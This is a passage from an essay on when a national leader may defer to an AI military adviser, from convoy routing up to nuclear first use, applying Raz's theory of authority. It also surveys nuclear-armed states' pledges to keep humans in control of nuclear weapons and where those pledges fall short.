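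- He knows why he trusts the adviser. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains that Raz's theory requires people to be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises that condition, but it suits a president, who can find out how the adviser did in tests, who ran them and what they left out. He doesn't need to know how the system works, any more than he needs to understand a calculator's circuits.
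- He can withdraw his trust. He needs the legal and technical power to stop using the adviser, and some idea of what would make him do so.
- He keeps a working alternative. Lackey warns of "epistemic catastrophe" when people stop trusting an authority after years of ignoring all other evidence. Lange similarly fears that experts who always defer will lose the skill to check an AI's advice.
- He answers for the result. He gives his reasons publicly where secrecy allows, and accepts the blame if the decision goes wrong.

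The president could pass all five tests and still order the strike without being able to judge whether it was wise. He would have told the adviser what he wanted and learned how well it had forecast similar crises. His staff could defend the fleet without the adviser. Afterwards he would say that he had ordered the strike and explain why he had trusted the forecast.

To pass the test of keeping a working alternative to the adviser, a government must pay officers to practise planning, even though the adviser does it better. The test is also easy to pass on paper, so a government that claims it could manage without the adviser should check by switching it off for a week during an exercise.

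### From convoy routes to nuclear weapons

Deferring to the adviser on a convoy's route usually passes the tests easily. The navy can compare the adviser's routes with the results of many earlier voyages, and an officer with a chart can produce a tolerable alternative in an hour. The leader doesn't need to see each route, as long as he has explained what matters, including any neutral ships he wants to avoid.

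Planning a campaign is harder, because the leader may pass the tests at first and fail them later. After two years of excellent plans, there may be nobody left who could write one without the adviser. It can also become harder to say who was responsible for a result. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how people turn from decision-makers into supervisors as AI systems take over the sorting and framing of information, and authority then spreads among designers, commanders and operators. A leader can guard against both problems by naming one officer to answer for each plan and by having staff occasionally write part of a plan themselves.

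A leader has much less evidence for trusting the adviser on whether to go to war than on routine decisions, because there are so few similar cases. He can also stop using the adviser more easily than he can withdraw from a war. If the adviser's past forecasts have been good, it may be reasonable to accept its forecast that a war would last two years and kill 50,000 people. Accepting its judgment that the war is worth fighting would be abdication, because that depends on how much the war's aims are worth.

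Raz might reach the same conclusion for a different reason. Besides the normal justification, the chapter *Raz's "Service Conception" of Authority* discusses his independence condition, which covers matters that people should decide for themselves even if someone else would decide better. Choosing a spouse is one example, and going to war might be another if self-government matters enough. But a president who chooses a bad war mostly harms other people, unlike someone who chooses a bad spouse, so the condition gives the president a weaker reason to ignore a better forecast.

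Using nuclear weapons first is the clearest case for refusing to defer. A president can't recall a missile after he loses trust in the adviser, and few people may be left to hold him accountable. If he can't see for himself why the launch is necessary, he should not order it on the adviser's word. He can much more safely defer to advice not to launch, because he can usually reconsider later.

### What nuclear states have promised

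Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons. North Korea and Israel are the exceptions. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which the association last reviewed in July 2026, collects the statements. The wording varies a good deal:

| State | Date | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026 | Keep a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use |
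| Russia | 2026 | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" |
| China | November 2025 | Humans take ultimate responsibility, and weapon systems stay under human control |
| United Kingdom | June 2022 | Human political control "at all times", however the country uses AI |
| France | August 2022 | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
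| India | February 2026 | Decisions on nuclear weapons stay under human control |
| Pakistan | 2024 | Endorsed a summit text with wording close to France's |

The text that Pakistan endorsed came from a September 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, which nearly 100 countries attended. It isn't legally binding, and China didn't sign it, according to Fortune (2024). Two months later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association.

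Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year makes a version of the principle national policy, stating that the use of AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in executing the president's nuclear decisions. That wording covers how people carry out a decision, but not how the president reaches it. The Trump administration's 2026 statement also covers the information that reaches him. But an officer who merely forwarded the adviser's recommendation to the president might count as a human in the loop.

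A president who always agreed with his adviser would satisfy all of these pledges. Under a 2012 Pentagon definition, a human is in the loop if a weapon needs a person to select and authorise its targets, even if that person never refuses. If the president approves every recommendation to launch nuclear weapons, requiring his approval won't prevent any launch the adviser recommends. Jensen and colleagues point out that language models could also shape the assessments and options that reach decision-makers, even while humans keep control of the decision.

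The pledges still have some value. If a launch needs a person's order, a software fault or an intruder can't start a nuclear war alone. Someone who has accepted a hundred recommendations may also refuse the next one if it is to launch.

Making the pledges more demanding would be difficult. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds that national positions on human control are not very clear. Russia opposes using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because it has no clear legal definition. The Arms Control Association knows of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to enforce the principle.

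Verification would be another obstacle. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that even highly intrusive inspections would struggle to verify limits on nuclear uses of AI. Such inspections could hardly establish whether a president had thought for himself. The article also suggests that AI could strengthen human control in some settings, so a general ban might remove useful safeguards.

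States can do more on their own. In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome calling for reviews to make nuclear forces less vulnerable to unauthorised control or manipulation by AI. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* adds that such reviews should check whether responsibility is clear and whether people can still interrupt or override automated processes. The reviews could also test whether a president would refuse a mistaken recommendation to launch.
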